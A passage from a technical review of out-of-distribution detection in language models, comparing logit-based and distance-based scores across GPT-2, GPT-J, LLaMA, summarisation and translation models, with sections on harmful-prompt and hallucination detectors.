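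Liu and colleagues also use LoRA, but they keep the original output layer. They place each sentence in a template that ends with the word "Output" and train the model to write the class name after it. A name can take several tokens ("positive" splits into "posi" and "tive"), so the detector reads only the first. If t(k) is the first token of the name of class k, the two logit-based scores are

MSP(x) = max_k p(t(k) | x)

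energy(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_t(k))

Two names with the same first token would get the same score, so the researchers rename one of them before training, for example from "position" to "location".

The probability in the first formula seems to come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary. If so, MSP here differs from MSP in an ordinary classifier, where the probabilities of the known classes must sum to one. A decoder can give most of its probability to words that name no class, which leaves little for the known classes and makes the MSP low. That should help detection once the model has learned to write class names, but before then the model may give them little probability even for ID inputs.

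### Energy ahead on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Cho and colleagues trained six models on all 150 intents of CLINC150 and used its out-of-scope requests as OOD inputs. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.932 | 0.958 | 0.776 | 0.763 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.954 | 0.976 | 0.824 | 0.798 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.962 | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.976 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
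| GPT-Neo | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| GPT-J | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.982 |

Energy is best in every row, and it was also best with all six models on held-out intents from Banking77. But with the four larger models, MSP is worse than both distance-based scores on CLINC150, so the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that logit-based scores in general do better on decoder models.

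Most of energy's advantage comes from the two smallest models. Between GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, the AUROC of the cosine score rises by 0.178, while that of energy rises by only about 0.001. Beyond GPT-2 large, the distance-based scores barely improve with size. Banking77 shows a similar jump at the same point. A steady effect of scale would probably be more gradual, so something else about the two small models or their training may be involved.

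The table is labelled as showing LoRA results for all these models, but for five of the six, the energy figures match those the paper reports elsewhere for adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into each layer. If this is a mix-up, it can't explain the large gaps in the first two rows. It could matter for the tiny margins in the other rows, because LoRA and adapter results at the same number of trainable parameters differ by up to 0.017.

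Cho and colleagues conjecture that distances do worse because the last token's vector suits next-token prediction but doesn't capture the meaning of the whole sentence. As stated, this can't be the full explanation, because the classification layer computes the logits from the same vector, h, so any information in the energy score must already be in h. The useful information could still lie in a few directions that the trained layer picks out, while next-token information in the other directions adds noise to the distances. Even then, one would need to explain why distances work so well on GPT-J, which also relies on its last token.

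The study also tested logits from a frozen decoder. When only the classification layer was trainable, energy had an AUROC of 0.830 on GPT-2 small and 0.919 on GPT-J. Full fine-tuning raised these to 0.968 and 0.984. The best method listed for BERT-base reached 0.983, with less than a fiftieth of GPT-J's parameters.

### Distances ahead on LLaMA

Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA models of 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. For near OOD, they took one domain of CLINC150, either banking or travel, and held out half of its intents. For far OOD, they trained on SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups and tested on several unrelated datasets. The table gives AUROCs for the 7B model before and after fine-tuning on all the training data:

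| ID data | Model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | frozen | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.441 | 0.571 |
| | fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.959 | 0.968 |
| SST-2 | frozen | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| | fine-tuned | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| CLINC150 banking | frozen | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| | fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.930 |

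In the frozen rows, the logit-based scores are at an obvious disadvantage because, unlike the distances, they depend on class names. The template doesn't describe the task or list the classes, so nothing in it leads the model to answer a newsgroup message with the name of a topic. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a model without fine-tuning often fails to produce class names.

The fine-tuned rows are a fairer comparison, and the distance-based scores lead by much less there. Their lead also depends on the threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID requests, the false positive rate (FPR@95) on the banking intents was 14.7% for the cosine score, 22.5% for energy, 23.1% for Mahalanobis and 26.9% for MSP. Only the cosine score had a clear lead, and energy was marginally better than Mahalanobis.

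Frozen models generally got better at near-OOD detection as they got larger. On the banking intents, the AUROC of the cosine score rose from 0.891 with the 7B model to 0.956 with the 65B model, and its FPR@95 fell from 58.7% to 20.0%. But the Mahalanobis score did slightly worse with the 30B model than with the 13B model. The 7B model did about as well as the frozen 65B model after fine-tuning, so avoiding fine-tuning is probably not a good enough reason to run the larger model.

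Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two other models. After fine-tuning on the banking intents, Llama 2 7B had nearly the same gap between cosine and energy as the original model (0.970 against 0.937). With OPT-6.7B, the gap was only 0.010 (0.932 against 0.922), and energy narrowly beat Mahalanobis. Cosine's lead over energy therefore varies between decoders of similar size, even within this study.

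They also tested *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. With the frozen 7B model and SST-2 as ID data, 16-bit numbers made little difference. With 8-bit numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.955 for Mahalanobis, from 0.990 to 0.960 for cosine and from 0.905 to 0.874 for MSP. The losses are similar, so quantization is no reason to prefer one family over the other. But the drop from 0.991 to 0.955 means that the Mahalanobis detector puts five times as many ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order. A developer who quantizes a model after setting up a detector should at least set the threshold again.

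### Scores that rank inputs backwards

The frozen 7B model's energy score on SST-2 had an AUROC of 0.368, meaning that a random film-review sentence scored higher than a random OOD text in only about 37% of pairs. The detector does worse than guessing because it tends to accept the OOD text and reject the review.

MSP had 0.905 in the same test. Some unfamiliar texts probably raise both label-word logits together, which raises energy but leaves MSP almost unchanged.

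Reversing the sign of the energy score would turn its AUROC of 0.368 into 0.632, but developers would need OOD examples to know to reverse it. The right sign also differs between LLaMA models. Energy had an AUROC of 0.571 on the frozen 13B model, where the same reversal would reduce it to 0.429. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, notes that choosing the sign on labelled validation data makes a detector semi-supervised. If the sign is chosen on the test data, the result measures only how separable the in-distribution and OOD examples are.

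Distances can also rank inputs backwards. Saghir studied small decoders, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, using nine features that summarise how a text's representation changes from layer to layer. On hate speech, the distance from ordinary texts had an AUROC of 0.444, although a classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.644. The centre of the hateful texts was further from the reference point, but those texts were more tightly clustered. For a single feature, a group's average squared distance from the reference point is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance. If ID texts are centred on the reference point with a variance of 9, their average is 9. OOD texts centred 2 away with a variance of 1 average 4 + 1 = 5, so most distance-based detectors would score them as less unusual.

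Text length can also reverse a ranking. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, scored texts by their likelihood under Llama 2. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data and SST-2 as OOD data, the AUROC was 0.008. The likelihood of a text is a product of one probability per token, so the long newsgroup messages almost always had a lower likelihood than the short film-review sentences. With the much longer IMDB reviews as OOD data, the AUROC was 0.755.

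An AUROC of 0.008 is nearly perfect separation in the wrong direction, and it seems to come mostly from differences in text length. This casts some doubt on the 0.997 and 0.998 for LLaMA's distances with 20 Newsgroups as ID data, because most of the OOD texts there are also short, and Liu and colleagues did not control for length. When Saghir compared texts within the same range of lengths, one spam detector's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530, though not every score fell as much. Length is less likely to explain the near-OOD results on CLINC150, since all the requests are short.

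### One example per class

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on very few examples. They cut the validation set to the same size, and the detectors take their reference vectors from that set. These are the AUROCs, with the model's accuracy on ID inputs:

| ID data | Examples per class | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1 | 46.3% | 0.500 | 0.991 | 0.756 | 0.850 |
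| | 5 | 71.3% | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| | 10 | 79.6% | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.951 |
| CLINC150 banking | 1 | 58.9% | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| | 5 | 88.2% | 0.863 | 0.962 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| | 10 | 94.9% | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.902 | 0.919 |

With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance has no spread to estimate, so it can't rank the inputs. The cosine score still works, reaching an AUROC of 0.991 on 20 Newsgroups with 20 reference vectors. Fine-tuning contributed little to this result. The fine-tuned model misclassified more than half of the ID messages, and the frozen model already separated these datasets almost perfectly.

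On the banking intents, which are a harder test, the cosine score leads energy by just 0.035 with one example. With five examples, energy is still better than Mahalanobis. So the few-shot results favour the cosine score in particular, not distance-based scores in general.

Mahalanobis distance has too little data even in the full experiment. CLINC150 has 20 validation sentences per intent, so half of the banking domain's 15 intents supply at most 160 reference vectors. LLaMA-7B's h has 4,096 numbers, so a covariance matrix estimated from 160 vectors cannot be inverted. The reported scores must rely on a pseudo-inverse or a similar repair, and a different repair could change them. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) proposes a covariance correction for this situation and notes that Mahalanobis distance works well when the dataset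 is large enough.

### Does isotropy explain the cosine result?

Liu and colleagues attribute the cosine score's success to the way LLaMA's representations spread out. They measure *anisotropy*, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of different sentences:

anisotropy = (1 / (n² − n)) · |Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(h_i, h_j)|

The result would be close to 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, and 1 if they all pointed the same way. On CLINC150, it was 0.473 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large, corresponding to angles of about 62° and 2.4°. RoBERTa's vectors therefore lie in a very narrow cone, which Liu and colleagues argue makes them hard to distinguish by cosine. They call LLaMA's representations isotropic, although 0.473 is well above 0.

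A narrow cone does not necessarily harm detection, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the similarities, however close together they are. In the study's own results, for example, the frozen RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B both had an AUROC of 0.998 with the cosine score when 20 Newsgroups was the ID data. On SST-2, RoBERTa-large had a lower AUROC than LLaMA-7B, 0.919 against 0.990.

Isotropy also can't easily explain why distances beat logits. Distances won by more than they did on LLaMA when a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large was tested on CLINC150's banking intents, with AUROCs of 0.821 for Mahalanobis and 0.793 for cosine, compared with 0.670 for MSP and 0.717 for energy. Liu and colleagues found that this RoBERTa often mistook questions about bills for questions about bank balances, which they attribute to the narrow cone. But fine-tuning can spread the cone out. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa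 that Podolskiy and colleagues examined, the class means were almost perpendicular.

The link between anisotropy and detection is conjecture, although the anisotropy itself was measured. LLaMA-7B and RoBERTa-large also differ in size, pre-training data and training objective. A more direct test would be to subtract the average vector from RoBERTa's representations, which removes the shared direction, and check whether the cosine score improves.

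### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways at once, and only some of these differences have evidence behind them:

| Difference | Cho and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small to GPT-J (6B) | LLaMA, 7B to 65B | Size tested within each study |
| Class scores and training | New classification layer | Model writes the class name | Tested, but only on SST-2 |
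| Position of the last token | End of the request | End of the template | Conjecture |
| Near-OOD data | Banking77 | One domain of CLINC150 | Conjecture |

Model size accounts for much of the contrast among the smaller models. Distance-based scores do poorly on GPT-2 small but nearly match logit-based scores on GPT-J. Size can't explain why the order reverses between GPT-J and LLaMA-7B, though, because the two models are almost the same size.

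The training objective is a better candidate for that. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on SST-2 in two ways. In generative fine-tuning, the model learned to write the class name. In discriminative fine-tuning, a new classification layer replaced the output layer, as in the GPT study. The generative version overfitted less, and all four detectors worked better with it, especially the distance-based ones. Plots of its representations showed the ID texts clustered by class and separate from the OOD texts.

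This makes it plausible that the added layer worsened the distance-based scores on GPT-J. However, the evidence comes from one far-OOD task, and nobody has run the same comparison on Cho and colleagues' intent data. Besides having different objectives, the two versions start from different output layers, one trained and one new. Chen and colleagues found that RoBERTa kept more of its pre-trained information when they trained the classification layer alone first. A new layer on LLaMA could cause a similar loss, but this is a guess. Generative training also doesn't remove the risk of overfitting, since the logit-based scores got worse as training went on in some of Liu and colleagues' far-OOD runs.

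The template may also matter. After the word "Output", LLaMA predicts a class name next, so its last vector should contain information about the class. When the input is a request without a template, the last vector isn't used to predict a class before training. Neither study varied the template, so this is speculation.

Newer work suggests that the choice of token vector affects detection. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used Gemma-2 models and sparse autoencoders, which represent each vector as a small set of active features. They found that averaging the features over all tokens gave a more stable signal than using the final token alone. This agrees with Cho and colleagues' suspicion about the last token, though their detector is of a different kind.

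Averaging has its own weakness, which *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with two-token texts. Suppose the token vectors of every ID text are close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of every OOD text are close to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between the averages can separate them, even though their tokens differ. Instead of averaging all tokens equally, the paper's method learns which ones to weight.

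The number of classes in each dataset could also explain part of the disagreement. The GPT models have 150 logits on CLINC150, while LLaMA has two on SST-2, and two numbers can hold far less information about an input. This doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the lead of distance-based scores on LLaMA hardly shrinks when there are more classes. The best distance-based score beat the best logit-based one by 0.032 on SST-2 and by 0.027 on 20 Newsgroups, which has 20 classes.

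### Newer open models

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeats the comparison of MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and cosine on newer open decoders such as Qwen3 or Gemma. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still relies on the LLaMA study for its account of how language models detect OOD inputs and repeats the isotropy explanation.

*Trust The Typical* (2026), the closest recent result, applied energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores to text embeddings to detect unsafe content. Energy had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis in five of six results in one group, but a lower one in all six results in another. All three scores had an FPR@95 above 80% throughout, which is too high to be usable. The study also tested for unsafe content rather than unseen intents, so it doesn't settle the disagreement about GPT-J and LLaMA.

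Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 and Mistral allow one comparison across model families. Their detector divides a text's likelihood under the original model by its likelihood under a fine-tuned copy. It needs no class labels, and its best AUROC on CLINC150 was 0.917. Podolskiy and colleagues' much smaller RoBERTa, which uses the labels and Mahalanobis distance, reached 0.982 in the same test. Zhang and colleagues think the 150 labelled classes explain RoBERTa's higher score. On SNIPS, where only five intents were in-distribution, the likelihood ratio scored higher, at 0.995 to RoBERTa's 0.978.

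In some newer systems, the decoder makes the decision itself. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a small classifier handles the requests it classifies with high confidence and passes the others to a larger model, along with a short list of likely intents. The larger model picks one of them or outputs "out of scope". Training the larger model requires no OOD requests. The researchers add a second copy of each training sentence, with a list that omits the correct intent and "out of scope" as the right answer.

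## Detection when the model writes free text

Suppose the bank replaces its intent classifier with a model that writes a reply to each customer. Without the list of 77 intents, a detector has no class probabilities to use and no class means to measure distances from. It may also now look for either unusual inputs, like the question about sports teams, or wrong outputs, like a reply that gives the wrong fee for an ordinary transfer. A detector that is good at finding one may be poor at finding the other.

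### Scoring every token

A model that writes text still classifies, but it does so once per token, and its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. The simplest way to keep the logit-based scores is to compute them at each step and average over the T tokens of the output y:

mean MSP(x) = (1/T) Σ_t max_v p(v | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

mean energy(x) = (1/T) Σ_t log Σ_v exp(z_{t,v})

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary and z_{t,v} is the logit of token v at step t. (This differs from the LLaMA classifiers described earlier, which read only the logits of the class names.)

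Perplexity, computed on the model's own output, is closely related to mean MSP. If the model always writes its most probable token, both use the same probabilities, but mean MSP is their arithmetic mean and perplexity is the reciprocal of their geometric mean. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, mean MSP is 0.63, while the geometric mean is 0.43, which gives a perplexity of 2.3. A single very uncertain token therefore affects perplexity more than mean MSP.

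Synonyms are a problem for all these scores. After "We have", the bank's model might give "blocked", "frozen", "cancelled" and "stopped" a probability of 0.25 each. MSP is then only 0.25, although any of the four words would do. In intent classification, an even split means the model is uncertain which label fits, but here it may only mean that several continuations are good.

A model can also assign high probability to a poor output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo et al., 2022) describes a summariser, trained on BBC articles, that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". The model is likely to assign high probability to every token of this stock sentence after the first few, so a logit-based score would classify the CNN article as in-distribution.

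### One distribution instead of class means

Jie Ren and colleagues adapt Ren's earlier method, relative Mahalanobis distance, to encoder-decoder models. They represent the input by averaging the encoder's last-layer vectors over all input tokens, and the output by averaging the decoder's last-layer vectors over all output tokens. Because there are no classes, they fit one mean and one covariance to all the training inputs, and another pair to the reference outputs in the training data.

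A single mean can be a poor summary of varied text, as in the earlier example with classes at −1 and +1. The relative version therefore subtracts the distance to a background distribution. There are no classes to pool here, so the background for inputs comes from general web text. For outputs, it comes from what the model writes when given web text.

They tested this on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Articles from other publishers served as near OOD, and Reddit stories, forum discussions and chats as far OOD. These are the AUROCs:

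| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other publishers | Reddit | Forums | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean MSP | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Mean energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
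| Relative, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, all three logit-based scores tend to rate in-distribution inputs as more OOD than the articles. Energy does much better on the far-OOD texts, and on chats it nearly matches the plain output distance, so the logit-based scores fail mainly on near OOD. Output distances work better than input distances on near OOD. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because poor summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from the reference summaries.

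They also trained a simple classifier to separate in-domain representations from those of web text. It reached 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail inputs, the best result for that dataset. Unlike perplexity, both this classifier and the relative score use web text for comparison. The plain output distance uses no web text, but it still beats all the logit-based scores on every dataset.

The background text matters more for translation. With an English–French model and nine test sets, the average AUROC was 0.48 for perplexity, 0.69 for the plain input distance and 0.84 for the relative input distance.

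### Working from probabilities alone

A team that uses another company's model may get output probabilities but no hidden representations. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) design two detectors for this situation.

The first applies the idea behind D2U to every token, by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. It uses the Rényi divergence, which for a vocabulary of V tokens is

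D_α(p) = log V + (1 / (α − 1)) · log Σ_v p_v^α

A smaller α gives unlikely tokens more weight. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have divergences of 0.84 and 0.73 at α = 2, but 0.74 and 0.23 at α = 0.5. The detector averages the divergence over the output. Anyone who implements it should check the sign, because the paper describes a high value as indicating uncertainty, while a distribution far from uniform is confident.

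The second detector needs some training inputs for reference. It averages the probability distributions across all the tokens in an output and finds the reference output with the most similar average. This is in effect a nearest-neighbour score computed on output probabilities instead of hidden representations. Darrin and colleagues found little benefit from more than about 1,200 reference inputs.

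They tested translation models on sentences in a closely related language (for example, Catalan for a model that translates Spanish) and on medical and parliamentary texts. They also tested a dialogue model, fine-tuned on customer conversations, on other kinds of dialogue. These are average AUROCs:

| Score | Other language | Other domain | Other dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
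| Mean MSP | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Mean energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Divergence from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Divergence from closest reference | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis, single mean | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

In each column, the better of the two new detectors beats Mahalanobis, but which one is better varies from column to column, and developers would have to choose in advance. The results were much weaker on BLOOMZ, a multilingual model tuned to follow instructions. With German as the unfamiliar language, the AUROC was 0.58 for the divergence from uniform, 0.66 for Mahalanobis and 0.71 for the divergence from the closest reference.

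### Why the two studies favour different scores

Ren and colleagues favour distances and Darrin and colleagues favour probabilities, but neither study tests the other's best detector. *RAINPROOF* uses a Mahalanobis score with a single mean and no background, a version that also did poorly on translation in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Darrin and colleagues blame the single mean for the weak results, since the encoder representations they plot form several separate clusters. Subtracting a background might have helped.

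The logit-based scores also did better in *RAINPROOF*, perhaps because of the test data. The in-domain texts are short everyday sentences, so medical and parliamentary texts are probably harder to translate, which makes the model less certain. A new domain can also be easier than the training data. Ren and colleagues' model translated legal texts better than in-domain ones, and perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.392 on the legal texts. Perplexity reached 0.657 on verses from the Koran, which the model translated worst. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since perplexity also failed on computing texts, which the model translated badly.

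For many teams, what the model's provider exposes will settle the choice:

| Score | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | The probability of each token written |
| Mean MSP | The largest probability at each step |
| Rényi divergence | The probability of every token in the vocabulary |
| Mean energy | The raw logits |
| Mahalanobis | Hidden representations, or a separate embedding model |

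Strictly speaking, a team that sees only probabilities can't compute energy, although *RAINPROOF* includes it as a baseline. The team can compute distances without access to the writing model by using a separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors. But those distances measure how unusual a text is for the embedding model, and the writing model may perform poorly on different texts.

Computing time matters less. In Darrin and colleagues' tests, the divergence from uniform took about 2 milliseconds per input. Mahalanobis distance took about 3 milliseconds per input, after 40 seconds of preparation, and searching for the closest reference took 90 milliseconds.

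### Unusual inputs are not always answered badly

Both studies also measured output quality. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets, then computed Kendall's τ between each score and the ratings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0 means no relation.

| Score | BBC (ID) | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chats | All four together |
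|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Relative, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and relative output, combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

With 100 summaries per dataset, each value has a sampling error of roughly 0.07, so the small ones could easily be zero. The input distance barely predicts which of two BBC summaries is better. Its correlation of 0.336 over all four datasets must come mostly from differences between the datasets, because the model summarises chats much worse than news. Perplexity predicts quality on familiar articles but loses this ability as the inputs become less familiar. Combining the two gives the best overall result, for much the same reason that HUQ worked on medical texts.

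On translation, perplexity was no use for recognising unfamiliar texts, but it predicted translation quality better than the distances did. Over all the test sets, its correlation with quality (τ) was 0.286, compared with 0.195 for the relative input distance. Combining the two gave 0.361.

Darrin and colleagues measured how BLEU changes when a system withholds the translations that a detector flags, with the threshold set to reject 20% of in-distribution inputs. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

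The model translated sentences in unfamiliar languages very poorly, with an average BLEU of 18.3 compared with 60.5 for ID sentences. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed 60% of these OOD sentences and raised the overall average from 50.1 to 55.3. For unfamiliar domains, the translations were nearly as good as those for ID sentences (43.3 compared with 46.9). Filtering removed 63% of these OOD sentences, and the overall average fell from 46.2 to 45.4. The detector caught a similar share of OOD sentences in both settings, but removing them raised average BLEU only where the model translated them badly.

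Across both kinds of shift, filtering by plain likelihood improved BLEU the most, by 7.2 points, compared with 6.7 for the divergence from uniform and 2.2 for Mahalanobis distance. Yet likelihood was the worst of the three at detecting OOD inputs. Darrin and colleagues argue from correlations that filtering by likelihood tends to remove OOD sentences that the model translates well. Their filtering results don't support this, since the average BLEU of the remaining OOD sentences rose by 4.2 points.

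### Distance from typical safe text

*Trust The Typical* uses distances to protect language models from harmful prompts. Its detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts (about 40,000) and flags text that is unlike them.

T3 embeds each prompt with three separate models, so it needs no access to the model it protects. In each embedding space, it draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's k nearest safe neighbours. Two features record whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. The other two depend on how many safe prompts fall inside a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k nearest neighbours among the test prompts. The four features from each embedding model give 12 numbers per prompt. A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of Gaussians then learns which values are normal for safe prompts.

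Half of these features depend on the other test prompts, so the same prompt could get a different score in a different batch. Benchmark results may therefore not hold for a service where harmful prompts are rare.

The version with the support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.994 on OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, and 0.958 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis score reached only 0.597 and 0.653 on OffensEval. Comparisons with logit-based baselines such as ReAct are less natural, because an embedding model has no class logits and these baselines need an added classifier.

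T3's results on tweets may partly reflect where the text came from. The safe prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant, so a detector could separate them from tweets without recognising offensiveness. T3's AUROC was only 0.580 on XSTest and 0.608 on BeaverTails, two other safety benchmarks.

The paper also tested a dataset of paired replies in which people had preferred one reply to the other. With the preferred replies as ID data and the rejected ones as OOD, no method did significantly better than chance. The paper attributes this to the ID data, which contained a lot of toxic text. With properly curated safe data, it reports an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as study questions. T3 can monitor replies as well as prompts, but it detects unusual text, which is useful for safety only if the reference texts are safe and harmful texts differ from them.

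### OOD scores for hallucinations

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (ICML 2026), Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, a different group from those behind the energy score and the LLaMA comparison, try to detect wrong outputs directly. They treat the output layer as a classifier over the vocabulary, compute an OOD score at each token, and average it over the answer. A low average is meant to indicate a hallucination, which they define as an incorrect answer.

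Many OOD scores need the mean of the training representations. A large language model's training data are enormous and often secret, so Liu and colleagues replace the mean with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. If the output layer has no bias term b, as in the Llama model they tested, this point is the origin.

Their first score, NCI, then reduces to

NCI = (w_c · h) / ‖h‖

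where c is the most probable token. This is the maximum logit divided by the length of h. The second, fDBD, takes the average distance from h to the decision boundaries, much like the D(h) in Extended LogitNorm, and also divides it by the length of h. Neither needs stored training vectors.

They tried both on commonsense multiple-choice questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, was 0.632 for perplexity, 0.661 for NCI and 0.692 for fDBD. For fDBD, they used only the 1,000 most likely alternative tokens, since boundaries with irrelevant tokens add noise. Using the whole vocabulary gave 0.682, and using only the most likely alternative gave 0.686, so most of the signal comes from that alternative.

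Liu and colleagues report that their detectors also beat other methods on further reasoning tasks and models. Still, an AUROC of 0.692 means the score ranks nearly a third of pairs in the wrong order, which is too many for a bank to rely on the score alone.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) found in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* that many scores based on the geometry of representations are highly sensitive to a change of task, such as a switch to mathematics questions. Correcting for this with a simple normalisation raised the AUROC by 34 percentage points in tests that mixed several domains. Without the correction, a detector may flag an unusual kind of question whether or not the answer is right.

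*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that angles between sentence embeddings can't separate correct answers from on-topic factual errors. For example, "the transfer costs £5" and "the transfer costs £15" would have very similar embeddings, although only one can be true. The paper also warns that many benchmarks prompt a model to write their false answers, so a detector may detect traces of the prompt instead of the error.

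### The likelihood ratio

Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under a fine-tuned model and its original, belongs to neither family, because it uses neither class scores nor distances. In logarithms, with higher values more in-distribution, the score is

ratio(x) = Σ_t [log p_fine-tuned(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) − log p_original(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})]

Suppose a banking request has 12 tokens, with an average probability of 0.2 under the fine-tuned model and 0.05 under the original. Its score is 12 · log 4, or about 16.6. If a sports question of the same length has averages of 0.04 and 0.05, its score is about −2.7.

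Dividing one likelihood by the other removes much of the length effect that made plain likelihood rank newsgroup messages backwards. A long text has a low likelihood under both models, and if fine-tuning hasn't changed its probability, the score is zero at any length. The relative Mahalanobis score is similar because, under the Gaussian assumption, subtracting the background distance also compares two densities, but for representations instead of tokens.

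A team that fine-tunes an open model already has both models and doesn't need to store vectors. But it has to run both on every input, and *Trust The Typical* says this takes too much computation. The paper also criticizes the method for assuming that the original model covers every kind of anomaly. If both models assign a garbled text about the same low probability, its score is near zero, which may or may not fall below the threshold.

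The likelihood ratio detects unusual inputs. Developers could also apply it to the model's replies, but a fluent reply that states the wrong transfer fee would probably score about as high as one that states the right fee.
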